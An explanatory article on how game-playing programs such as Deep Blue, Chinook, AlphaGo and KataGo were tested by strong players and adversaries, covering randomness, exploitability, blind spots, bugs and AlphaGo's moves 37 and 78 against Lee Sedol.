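# Testing learned game-playing programs with strong human opponents: randomness, invention and unexpected failure

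## How learned agents differ from hand-written game programs

Researchers have used programs that play games such as chess, Go, poker and StarCraft to gauge progress in artificial intelligence since the field began. For most of that time, programmers wrote a program's knowledge of the game by hand, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. Over the past decade, the strongest programs in many games have instead learned through training, often by playing millions of games against themselves. Trained programs have found good moves that no expert had proposed, but some outplay professionals and then blunder in positions an amateur could handle. Developers ask strong players to look for such blunders because reading the code does not reveal them.

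### One move through a classical program

A classical program is one whose search and position scoring people wrote. The chess program Stockfish was of this kind in its earlier versions, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the version that won a computer championship in 2016. Its scoring function multiplies each item in a long list of hand-chosen features by a weight and adds up the products:

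v(s, w) = φ(s) · w

Here s is the position, φ(s) is the list of features (such as material, pawn structure and king safety), and w is the list of weights, which the developers tuned partly by hand and partly automatically.

In an invented example, White can either capture a pawn with the queen or bring a knight back to guard the king. The program tries each move, then Black's replies, then White's answers to those, down to some depth. This is called tree search. The program scores the position at the end of each line, perhaps adding 1.0 for the extra pawn and subtracting 0.4 for the exposed king, for a total of +0.6. It then works backwards by the minimax rule, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does. If one Black reply traps the queen, the capture's score drops to about −8 no matter how good the other lines look, and the program plays the knight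 move.

Chess has too many continuations for a program to examine them all, so the program also needs rules for discarding unpromising ones. According to Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 at a depth of 50 half-moves considers an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available.

### The same move through a learned agent

A learned agent uses a trained neural network to choose its moves, with or without search. Many are modelled on AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from the position. AlphaZero combines the two in a single network with two outputs. Its value output is the expected result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win, which also allows for draws.

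Given the position above, the policy output might put 55% on the capture and 30% on the knight move. An agent without search would choose from those probabilities. AlphaZero first runs a tree search of several hundred simulated lines of play. Each simulation works down the tree, favouring moves with a high probability, a good average value so far and few earlier simulations. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that value to the running average of every move on the path. Early simulations mostly follow the capture. Once some of them reach the reply that traps the queen, the capture's average falls and later simulations shift to the knight move. After 800 simulations, 600 might have gone through the knight move and 150 through the capture, and AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations.

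Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a learned agent, searched 80 thousand chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a hand-written program, searched 70 million. Go programmers usually measure the size of a search in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move.

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so it plays its first games at random. It learns through self-play, in which the program plays both sides using its latest network and search, and records each position, the search's move probabilities and the final result. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's value output closer to the actual results and its policy output closer to the search's move probabilities. The adjusted network plays the next games. DeepMind's run took 44 million games for chess and 21 million for Go. A program that no longer learns or changes while people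 test it is called a frozen agent.

### Four sources of randomness

Randomness enters a game program at four points, two of which affect classical programs as much as learned ones. Even so, learned agents have a reputation for unpredictability, which people often attribute to randomness.

The most direct source of randomness is sampling, in which the program draws its move from a set of probabilities. AlphaZero did this during training, choosing moves in proportion to their simulation counts, but in test matches it always took the move with the highest count. KataGo, an open-source Go program in the AlphaZero line, can sample in real games too. One version of *gtp_example.cfg*, its file of example match settings, sets a "temperature" of 0.5 for the opening, falling to 0.10 later. Under the usual formula, the program raises each move's count to the power of one divided by the temperature,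 then chooses in proportion to the results. If two moves have counts of 300 and 200, the second has a 31% chance of being played at temperature 0.5 and a 1.7% chance at 0.10. If the second move is a blunder, a tester has to reach the position about 40 times at the lower temperature to have an even chance of seeing it.

Timing is a less obvious source of variation. Fast programs split the search among several processors that share a table of positions already analysed. A contributor to *Different analysis result when doing parallel search*, a discussion on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, explains how small differences in timing can change the result. In one run, the first processor stores the result that a position is won, and a second processor uses it to find a better move. In the next run, the first processor is slightly slower, so the second finds no stored result, searches less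 deeply itself and evaluates the position as a draw. Stockfish's developers accept this variation. When one of them added four-thread checks to the project's automatic tests in September 2025, the accompanying note said that the runs "won't be deterministic, of course" (reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250928-1845*, 2025).

Training uses its own random numbers. AlphaZero used them to set the starting weights, pick moves in self-play and add noise to the move probabilities so that the program would explore. Running the same code with different random numbers would produce a different network, quite possibly with different weaknesses. This randomness affects which agent the developers get, but it adds no variation to the agent's play once training ends and the agent is frozen.

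The game itself may involve chance, as when a dealer shuffles cards. Game theorists model this as an extra player. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines a "chance player" that follows a fixed random rule and does not try to win. A poker program that always makes the same decision given the same cards and betting will still win some sessions and lose others.

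### Learned is not the same as random

A program is deterministic if it always gives the same move for the same position and settings, and stochastic if the move can vary. Either kind of program can use knowledge that people wrote or that training produced. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes tests of computer speed, needs programs that do identical work on every run. Its *706.stockfish_r* test uses a version of Stockfish that can score positions with either the older hand-written function or, in close positions, a neural network. SPEC runs both methods on a single thread and checks the output of each against a stored answer. SPEC warns in its documentation that neither Stockfish nor any other leading tree-search program can reasonably be made deterministic when it runs on several threads.

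| | Repeats its move | May vary its move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written scoring | Stockfish in SPEC's test, classical setting, one thread | The same program on several threads |
| Learned scoring | Stockfish in SPEC's test, neural setting, one thread | KataGo with a temperature above zero |

(Stockfish with a neural network is really a hybrid, since people still wrote its search.)

Repeatability also depends on the program's settings. In amchess's TalkChess discussion *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), a contributor who posts as syzygy calls single-threaded search "a kind of fake determinism", because changing the size of the memory table is enough to change the moves. A tester who wants to reproduce a loss therefore has to record the settings along with the moves.

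A trained network with fixed weights that always takes its top move and runs on one processor is deterministic. If it blunders in some position, it will blunder there every time. This helps a developer study the mistake and helps an opponent win the same game twice, but it doesn't help anyone find the position beforehand.

### Why learned failures are hard to foresee

If the classical Stockfish undervalues king safety, a programmer can find the king-safety feature, read its weight and change it. Whatever AlphaZero's network learned about king safety is spread over a very large number of weights, and no line of code states the rule. KataGo's developers could not edit a faulty judgement directly, so they added a setting, off by default, that steers the program away from one corner opening that "some networks misevaluate".

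Hand-written programs also surprise their developers, so the difference from learned agents is one of degree. According to its FAQ, Stockfish discards so many moves that it misses some short checkmates that a plain minimax search would find at a lower depth. But its developers can identify the cause because they wrote the rules for discarding moves.

The other reason is that self-play covers only a small and particular part of the game. Timbers and colleagues put the number of decision points in Go at around 10^170, and 21 million training games touch almost none of them. The network has to generalise to the rest from games the agent played against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that an agent trained against its current self can overfit, meaning that its skill fits the training games too closely to carry over to others. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge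 in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a queue of self-play games in which better games replace earlier ones. Positions of a kind the agent has learned to avoid may therefore vanish from its training data, so that it is no longer trained to judge them correctly.

Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero for Go, which beat two older programs in every game without any search. They then froze it and trained a second program solely to beat it, a trained adversary. The adversary did not pass until the board was nearly full. Both sides then passed, and the adversary won on scoring, although the frozen agent's value network had put the agent's chance of winning at 100%. The researchers' best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of its training and had since "forgotten" that passing there loses. More search made the exploit take longer to find but did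 not remove it. The researchers also note that human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the game to the frozen agent, while most Go software counts every stone left on the board. The failure was real under the rules the agent trained on, but a Go player might not consider it important.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues tested Go programs on slightly altered positions in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2022. They took positions from games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself, and added one or two stones that changed neither the best move nor the likely winner. In 58% of the games, they found at least one position where adding two such stones made KataGo, searching 50 simulations per move, play a losing move. Amateurs who checked a sample agreed that the move was obviously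 inferior in 90% of the cases. In one example, the policy network gave the right move such a low probability that the search failed to identify it as the best. Fifty simulations is a small search (KataGo's example settings allow 500 visits), so the 58% figure does not apply to the program at full strength. The same kind of failure might still occur there if the policy network gives the right move a low enough probability.

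A blind spot is a class of positions that an agent systematically misjudges. Search only partly protects against blind spots. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest error up the tree. But errors cancel only when some evaluations are too high and others too low, and in a blind spot most are wrong in the same direction.

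The process that leaves blind spots also finds new ideas. In an interview partly reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind describes self-play as a long accumulation of tiny discoveries that eventually goes beyond what people know. The famous example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators at first took for an operator's error. Such moves make testing difficult, because a strange move may be a blunder or an improvement, and when the agent is stronger than any human, no referee can always tell which. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only for mistakes that a beginner could recognise. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, used a special family of endgame puzzles for which a solver can compute the perfect move, but neither method covers an ordinary middle game.

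### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Average-case performance is how well an agent does against its usual opponents, which match scores and ratings measure. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 test games against Stockfish, which is strong evidence of how it performs against Stockfish in particular. Worst-case performance is how well an agent does against the opponent that is most effective against it, who may otherwise be a weak player.

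For two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the worst case has an exact measure. The best response to an agent is the strategy that does best against that one fixed opponent. Exploitability is how far the agent then falls below the value of the game:

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

The agent's strategy, π, is the probability it gives to each move in each situation. The best response to π is b(π), and v(π, b(π)) is the agent's expected result against that response. The value of the game, v*, is the expected result when both sides play perfectly. The difference δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)) is zero for a perfect strategy and positive for any strategy that an opponent can exploit, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. Where moving first or second matters, Timbers and colleagues compute δ(π) for each seat and take the average. The values of the game for the two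 seats then cancel out, so the tester need not know them.

Finding b(π) exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for the smaller forms of poker and infeasible for Go. Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones in games like chess. A very strong deterministic program that loses to a single clever line has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on move one, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much effort it takes to learn the winning line. In chess, their adversary learned to beat an early version of their agent but failed against later ones. They suspect that it never won a game by luck and so had nothing to learn from. Attacks like this can only establish a lower bound on exploitability, so the failures against later versions do not limit how exploitable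 those versions might be.

In practice, researchers rely on approximate tests of an agent, such as whether humans can beat it. How much this reveals depends on what the humans are trying to do. In an exhibition match, a strong player tries to win a short series, usually by playing the way that works against other people, and the score estimates the agent's usual strength. In adversarial probing, the player looks for the agent's weaknesses. They may try moves that would be poor against a person, steer for positions that self-play is unlikely to have visited, and return to the same position repeatedly to see whether the reply changes. Losing most of the games doesn't matter if one of them reveals a failure that someone else can repeat.

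## Deep Blue and Chinook: testing classical programs

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in February 1996, after very little testing. Murray Campbell, who did much of the work on its scoring function, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that the final chess chips arrived three weeks before the match and that programming errors crashed the program during play. Deep Blue still won the first game. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov then studied its play, found weaknesses, and won three of the remaining five games and drew two. For the rematch in May 1997, IBM doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions per second and hired a strong player to find its weaknesses before Kasparov did.

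### A grandmaster as tester

Campbell said the commercial chess programs of the time were "trivial opponents". Deep Blue beat them so easily that the team learned nothing from the games. In August 1996 the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the team full time. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article, he played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with the situations it handled badly. Three more grandmasters, Miguel Illescas, John Fedorowicz and Nick de Firmian, joined for the last two months to work on openings.

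In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu, who designed the chess chip, explained that Benjamin played "take-back chess" every day instead of normal games. If an idea failed, Benjamin took his moves back and tried another, until he found a bad move by Deep Blue that he could reproduce. Each success gave the programmers a position to work on. Researchers began to need this kind of adversarial probing for neural networks more than a decade later.

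Benjamin's best-known discovery was a flaw in how Deep Blue used its rooks. A rook is strongest on an open file, a column with no pawns, and Deep Blue's scoring function added points for a rook on one. Benjamin noticed that whenever Deep Blue could open a file by exchanging pawns, it did so too early, which often just led to an exchange of rooks. A grandmaster would keep the file closed, line up pieces behind the pawn and open the file at the best moment. The scoring function gave no points for this preparation, so Hsu added a bonus for a rook on a file that its side could open later. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue lined up its pieces behind a closed file, and Kasparov had to defend throughout.

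Most complaints took longer to resolve. As it searched, Deep Blue printed the line of play it currently predicted, and Benjamin reported strange moves even if they appeared only for an instant. Campbell then had to work out whether the fault lay in the search, the scoring function or Benjamin's judgement. The chip recognised about 8,000 patterns by Campbell's count, and software set the value of each pattern in each context. After changing values, the team reran a large set of test positions to check that Deep Blue still solved those it had solved before. Campbell called the work slow and painful, and said it took the vast majority of his time.

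Some moves that looked like faults were good. Campbell described many cases in which the team assumed a bug, investigated at length and found that every other move would have lost or made the position much worse. He said that by the end, strange moves were almost always good.

Late changes also introduced faults. Shortly before the rematch, automatic tuning indicated that all the values for king safety should be higher. The team raised them so far that the scores hit a fixed maximum, and Deep Blue could no longer distinguish a very bad king position from an extremely bad one. Hsu blamed this for some odd play around the kings in the first game. The fault had a precise cause that was easy to explain, but the engineers had not noticed it before the match.

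### The bug in game 1

A bug is a difference between what the programmers meant the code to do and what it does. The early mishandling of open files was not a bug in this sense, since Deep Blue was following the rule it had been given. In February 1997, the team found a bug: Deep Blue's search was counting a queen that wasn't on the board. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* traces the fault to Hsu's new chip. The programmers spent two weeks changing the software to work around it. A good result is weak evidence that the code is correct. Campbell told the Computer History Museum that a chess program could contain horrendous errors and still play reasonably, because its search kept finding moves that held on to its pieces.

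Deep Blue still had a bug in the rematch. In the first game, on 3 May 1997, Kasparov had a winning position when Deep Blue, playing Black, moved a rook to the far end of the board on its 44th move (44...Rd1 in chess notation). The game ended after Kasparov's reply. Campbell told a radio producer, Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched to a completely different one at the last second. A bug had made it play a random move.

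In the online forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt first dismissed the idea of a random move as nonsense, then withdrew the objection when another contributor quoted Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*. According to the quoted passages, Deep Blue was going to give check with the rook (44...Rf5). The bug that caused the random move had already made Deep Blue Jr, a smaller version of the machine, give away a pawn for no reason in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. It came from the way the program handled its time limits. Joe Hoane, another member of the team, fixed the bug, which had "haunted" them for over a month, on the night after game 1.

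Two of Deep Blue's builders agree on what happened, though neither explains in the quoted passages how the time handling produced the wrong move. The team had seen the symptom weeks earlier in the training match but had not removed the cause. A timing fault is hard to trace because setting up the same position may not reproduce it. The programmer also has to recreate the timing and find the step where the played move diverges from the intended one. Changing the code there removes the fault from every position in which it could have occurred.

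Repairing a program overnight is risky. After the 1996 match, Campbell told Scientific American in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the team had been very conservative about changes between games because there was no time to test them properly.

The popular version of the story also claims that the bug won the match for IBM, because Kasparov took the random move for a sign of very deep calculation and afterwards overestimated the machine. The bug is well documented, but Campbell offered this account of its effect only as a theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the theory ridiculous and that the move had no effect on him. TIME attributes the surprising move in game 2 to the bug, which contradicts both Campbell and Hsu.

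### Positions that classical programs misjudged

Strong players knew of several kinds of position that chess programs misplayed because of the way classical programs work. The best-known problem is the horizon effect. A program that looks eight half-moves ahead does not examine the ninth. Suppose it will unavoidably lose its queen on the eighth half-move. If it first attacks an enemy piece with a pawn, the opponent must spend a move answering, and the loss of the queen moves to the tenth half-move, beyond the horizon. The program's score no longer includes the loss, so it plays the pawn move. It may go on making such delaying moves, weakening its position each time, and still lose the queen.

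A program can also miss an opponent's escape that lies beyond its search horizon. Near the end of game 2 in 1997, with Kasparov almost beaten, Deep Blue made a move that allowed him to draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side can't escape. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the drawing line ran slightly deeper than Deep Blue's search. Kasparov missed it too and resigned. The error became known when chess players on the internet analysed the game.

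Closed positions, in which locked pawns block the board, caused a different problem. There is little to capture and plans take many moves, so most lines end with much the same score, and the program must rely on how its scoring function rates slow manoeuvres. Open positions with many captures suited the machines. Campbell, a strong amateur, said that to beat a program he had to find a concept it did not understand and steer the game towards it, but he had no hope once play became open and tactical.

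Programs also tended to count material too literally. Chess players usually value a rook at five pawns and a bishop or knight at three. Kasparov's win in game 1 depended on a position where this count was misleading. On move 28 Deep Blue abruptly opened the board by advancing a pawn. Kasparov captured it, and two moves later he let one of Deep Blue's bishops take a rook while he took the other bishop. He had given up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, which put him about one pawn behind.

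By move 32 Kasparov had pawns side by side on f5 and g6, and Deep Blue, playing Black, had no pawn that could block or capture them. The queens came off on moves 34 and 35. Deep Blue's two rooks should have been worth more than Kasparov's rook and bishop, but they had no good squares. Kasparov exchanged the other pieces and advanced his pawns to f6 and g7, where the g-pawn was one step from becoming a queen, and Deep Blue's operators resigned on move 45. The pawns had needed 13 moves to decide the game, far more than the search could follow in full. Schaeffer and Plaat describe this as the kind of position in which computers were notoriously weak. They add that later analysis found Deep Blue could have drawn after the exchange of queens if it had searched a few half-moves deeper. Deep Blue may have given less weight to material than its rivals did, since its scores in this game reportedly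 differed greatly from those of Fritz, a commercial program used by the commentators.

Players called this approach anti-computer chess. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that it means deliberately choosing moves that are not the best, in the belief that the computer will handle the resulting position even worse. If that belief is wrong, the player is worse off. In game 2 Kasparov chose a closed position, which the revised Deep Blue played very well. He later told the New York Times that playing against his own instincts had been a mistake.

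In game 6, Kasparov allowed a knight sacrifice that gives White a strong attack. Commercial programs of the time could not use it, because they hurried to win back a pawn and let the attack fade, and a computer-chess publication had recently described a player easily beating a program from Black's side. Deep Blue's high values for king safety kept it attacking, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, losing the match by 3½ to 2½. Hsu's team had looked at the same position with a grandmaster about two months earlier. Schaeffer and Plaat think that Kasparov played two moves in the wrong order. Hsu believes that he was gambling on the old weakness, in which case he was relying on a test of other programs that no longer applied to Deep Blue.

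### Winning the same game twice

A player who has beaten a deterministic program can beat it again by repeating the same moves, which makes match scores misleading. Ten identical wins are evidence of only one weakness.

A stochastic agent makes repetition less certain. Suppose that the winning line needs a particular reply from the agent at each of ten moves, and that the agent gives each of those replies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the whole line recurs is

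0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of attempts. A tester will see the line again about once in three tries. If the line needs 40 such replies, the chance falls to about 1.5%, and a tester may well conclude that the first win was luck.

The calculation covers one exact sequence of moves, so it gives the opponent's chance of winning again only if every other reply would have saved the agent. If the agent has a blind spot, its other replies may also lose, and the weakness can recur despite random move choice, as later happened with KataGo.

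Programmers of classical engines guard against simple repetition by randomising the opening. A typical program has an opening book, a stored collection of moves that people or earlier analysis have found sound. Where the book offers several moves, the program picks one at random. If it chooses among three equally likely moves on each of four turns, an opponent who needs one particular sequence will get it once in 81 games on average. Choosing at random barely weakens the program because all the moves are respectable. It also gives developers varied games when they play two versions of a program against each other. After the book runs out, the program may be as deterministic as before, so an opponent who reaches the right position can still repeat a winning line. Checkers tournament rules provide the same variety by requiring the first three moves of each game to be drawn at random.

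Deep Blue was probably not fully repeatable even outside its opening book. Its search ran on roughly 500 processors that shared information about the position, so variations in their timing could affect the result. Its choice of move could also depend on when its time ran out. Hyatt reproduces Deep Blue's log for the 37th move of game 2, the move that made Kasparov suspect human help. At one search depth, Deep Blue ranked a queen move (Qb6) highest, with a score of 55. At the next depth, the queen move's score fell to 32, and a bishop move (Be4) replaced it with a score of 37. The program stopped soon afterwards and played the bishop move. If its time had run out early in that last stage, it would have played the queen move, as Kasparov expected. The log's timer reads 199 when the search stops, apparently in seconds, although Schaeffer and Plaat wrote shortly after the match that the move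 took about 15 minutes.

### How the checkers proof covers every opponent

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta started the checkers program Chinook in 1989 to challenge Marion Tinsley, the world champion, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook in their 1992 title match. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, but its long series of games with Tinsley had not settled which of them was better, and they could play no more.

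Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play from the standard starting position leads to a draw, and gave a strategy that never loses from there with either colour. Game theorists call this a weak solution. An ultra-weak solution proves the result without giving a strategy for reaching it, and a strong solution gives the correct result for every position that can arise. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for a strong solution.

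The researchers worked from both ends of the game. They built a database of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They began with one piece, where the side that has it wins, and used those results to settle every position with two pieces, then three, and so on. A search program worked forward from the start of the game, following lines of play until they reached a position in the database or the search settled them. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces disappear quickly and the search can reach the database.

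The proof covers every opponent because it includes a Black answer to every legal White move. It needs only one adequate Black move in each position where Black is to play, because it only has to show that Black can't be forced to lose. For example, after Black opens with 9–13 (a move from square 9 to square 13), White has seven legal replies, and the proof gives a Black answer to each that secures at least a draw.

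To show that White is equally safe, the researchers needed one good White answer to each of Black's seven possible first moves. The analysis of 9–13 already provides one. For five of the others, White's answer forces a capture and leaves a single position to solve. For the last, 12–16, the researchers chose an answer that leaves Black seven replies, and solved the position after each. The total is 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings, out of roughly 300 possible three-move sequences. The forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, around one in five million of the total. It could skip the rest because a player following the strategy never needs to know their value.

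The proof contains an answer to every legal move an opponent can make, whether the opponent is a champion, a beginner making absurd moves or another program trained to find mistakes. No test against human players gives this kind of assurance. The value of checkers is a draw, and a best response to the strategy achieves only a draw, so the strategy's exploitability is zero.

The guarantee applies to games from the standard starting position, so it does not by itself cover a tournament game that begins with a randomly drawn opening. It ensures at least a draw, but the proof may not show how to win if the opponent blunders. It also does not apply to the version of Chinook that played Tinsley, which had only part of the endgame database and no proof to follow.

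The proof was also produced by software, which can have bugs. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their computations, had some of them checked independently and compared the main lines with published human analysis. The only errors they found in that comparison were in the human analysis. They argue that a single wrong value deep in the tree would be very unlikely to change the final result. That argument supports the conclusion that the game is a draw better than it supports each move of the strategy, because an opponent who found the position with the wrong value could steer towards it.

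Chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, about the square of the number in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. Go has far more positions than chess.

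## AlphaGo: an unexpected move and an unexpected collapse

Nobody can prove a strategy for Go as Schaeffer's team did for checkers, so DeepMind could only test the reliability of its Go program, AlphaGo, by having it play. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it and dead if nothing can save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

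AlphaGo was a learned agent with a policy network, a separate value network and a tree search. Unlike AlphaZero, it began by imitating people. Its policy network trained for four weeks on 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, then for a week on self-play. Its value network trained on 30 million self-play games. These figures come from a Go forum member's summary of a June 2016 talk by Aja Huang, the lead programmer, in the discussion *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016).

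### Fan Hui's private testing

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional in an even game. DeepMind kept the match secret. Toby Manning recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before the company would tell him why it wanted him. Fan told Scientific American that he fought harder after losing the first game, but he still lost the rest. He won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, so AlphaGo was less dependable than the official score suggests.

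DeepMind then invited Fan back as an adviser to find the program's faults. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, he says that he played it morning and afternoon and found a "big weakness", but he does not describe the positions. Another member of the team explains that AlphaGo handled most of the game extremely well but some parts of it very poorly. In those parts, it could treat a dead group as alive, or a live group as dead. The team called such errors delusions and found it very hard to predict which positions would cause them.

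When Joel Benjamin found that Deep Blue opened files too early, Hsu could add a bonus to the scoring function. DeepMind had nothing similar to edit in response to Fan's discoveries. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, an analysis written before the next match, had noted that IBM's engineers could fix Deep Blue between games but that AlphaGo might be harder to correct. In the film, one team member suggests using a local search of Huang's to generate a new set of training data, then says there is no time. The team was also a day behind because some tests of the latest version, number 18, had gone wrong and needed rerunning. The developers stopped changing the code, knowing that delusions could still occur in the match.

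Version 18 was much stronger than the program that had beaten Fan. Huang said in a talk that the difference was three to four stones, meaning that the older version would need that many extra stones at the start for an even game. But this estimate came from games between versions of AlphaGo. If both versions misjudged the same kind of position, neither would exploit the other's mistakes, and the fault would barely affect the rating. The film also mentions an evaluation match with one win and one loss. The loss would have made the team look "extremely foolish" in public.

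The developers knew roughly how often delusions occurred. David Silver, who led the research, said in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*David Silver*) that AlphaGo had a delusion in about a fifth of its games, and that it could last for tens of moves. The program seemed far stronger than any person unless it had a delusion, which made it weaker. Before the match in Seoul, the team members each held up fingers to show how many of the five games they expected to win, and Silver held up four.

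If each game has a 20% chance of a delusion, independently of the others, and every delusion costs the game, the chance of exactly one loss in five is

5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The chance of losing no games is about 33%, and the chance of losing the match, by losing three or more games, is about 6%. Silver described his prediction only after the result was known, and he says his colleagues' guesses varied widely. But the film shows that the team worried beforehand about losing because of a delusion.

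### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, admits that he had expected an easy victory and saw the match as a casual experiment. He lost the first game. In the second, AlphaGo played Black, and its 37th move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge of the board. Go players count lines from the edge, and teachers say that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take territory along the fourth line underneath, and players had thought that this gave away too much.

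Experts could not tell whether the move was good. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating on the game, said on air that he didn't know. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher who was watching in London, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that a colleague explaining the game stopped in surprise, and that the people in the room then spent an hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Fan came to admire the move because it made Black's scattered earlier stones work together. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), says that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

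It is harder to establish how much the move contributed to the win. Hassabis calls it decisive, but soon after the match Chris Maddison, another member of the team, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that it is generally difficult in Go to tell which moves decide a game.

When a member of the team looked up AlphaGo's figures, they gave a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37. This number measures how unusual the move was. It does not measure how good the move was, since the policy network had learned to predict the moves of strong players. In the design that DeepMind published, the search uses such probabilities to decide what to examine first. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest total of

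Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the simulations through move a, and P(a) is the policy network's probability for that move. N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n(a) is the number that continued with move a, and c is a constant the developers choose. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P(a) that few simulations have tried.

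In an invented example, c is 5, and the leading move has a probability of 50% and nearly all the simulations so far. The program provisionally values any untried move at 0.1 below the leader. A move with a probability of 10% gets its first simulation almost at once, but one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets its first only when N reaches about 50,000, because its bonus starts tiny and grows only with the square root of N. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, so this delay was short at the position actually on the board.

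If the positions that follow the move then score well, Q(a) rises above the leading move's average, and the low probability soon has little effect. Maddison said the search starts from human-like preferences but can override them when it finds moves with better results.

Positions further down the tree get only a small share of the simulations. If the search reaches a position 2,000 times but would need to reach it 50,000 times before trying a particular strong reply, it never tries that reply. The search can therefore find an improbable move for the program to play now and still miss an equally improbable reply by the opponent several moves later.

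### Move 78

Lee used the third game partly as a test. According to Silver, he was losing when he created a double ko out of nothing. A ko is a shape in which the two players could keep recapturing single stones forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before taking back. Lee knew that Go programs had always mishandled double kos. SmartGo had also noted that Fan's five games did not test a long ko fight, more complex fighting, or boards with several unresolved local positions. AlphaGo handled the double ko perfectly and won, leaving Lee 3–0 down. Targeting a well-known fault of older programs had not helped him, much as Kasparov found in the last game against Deep Blue.

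In the fourth game Lee played White. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, AlphaGo did better in the first half and had built a large area in the centre that the commentators expected to become its territory. Lee spent much of his remaining time on move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones) inside that area, where the commentators had found no good move for White. AlphaGo gave the move a probability of 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* rounds this to 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gives for move 37.

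AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the program did not recognise the error until move 87, then explained that he was referring to the output of the value network. His figures, reproduced in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), put AlphaGo's chance of winning at around 70% at move 79, and the network's estimate "dived" on move 87. AlphaGo therefore chose at least four moves, from 79 to 85, using a badly wrong estimate.

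More strange moves followed. The Coconote transcript records a developer in the control room predicting that the people watching would laugh at the next one. Someone asked whether Huang, who placed the stones for AlphaGo, had misplaced one, but he had not. The display showed that the search had looked 95 moves ahead, the furthest one team member had ever seen, compared with 50 or 60 in the first game. A search can follow one line that far and still miss the reply that matters. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was 18.2% shortly before it resigned, after 180 moves.

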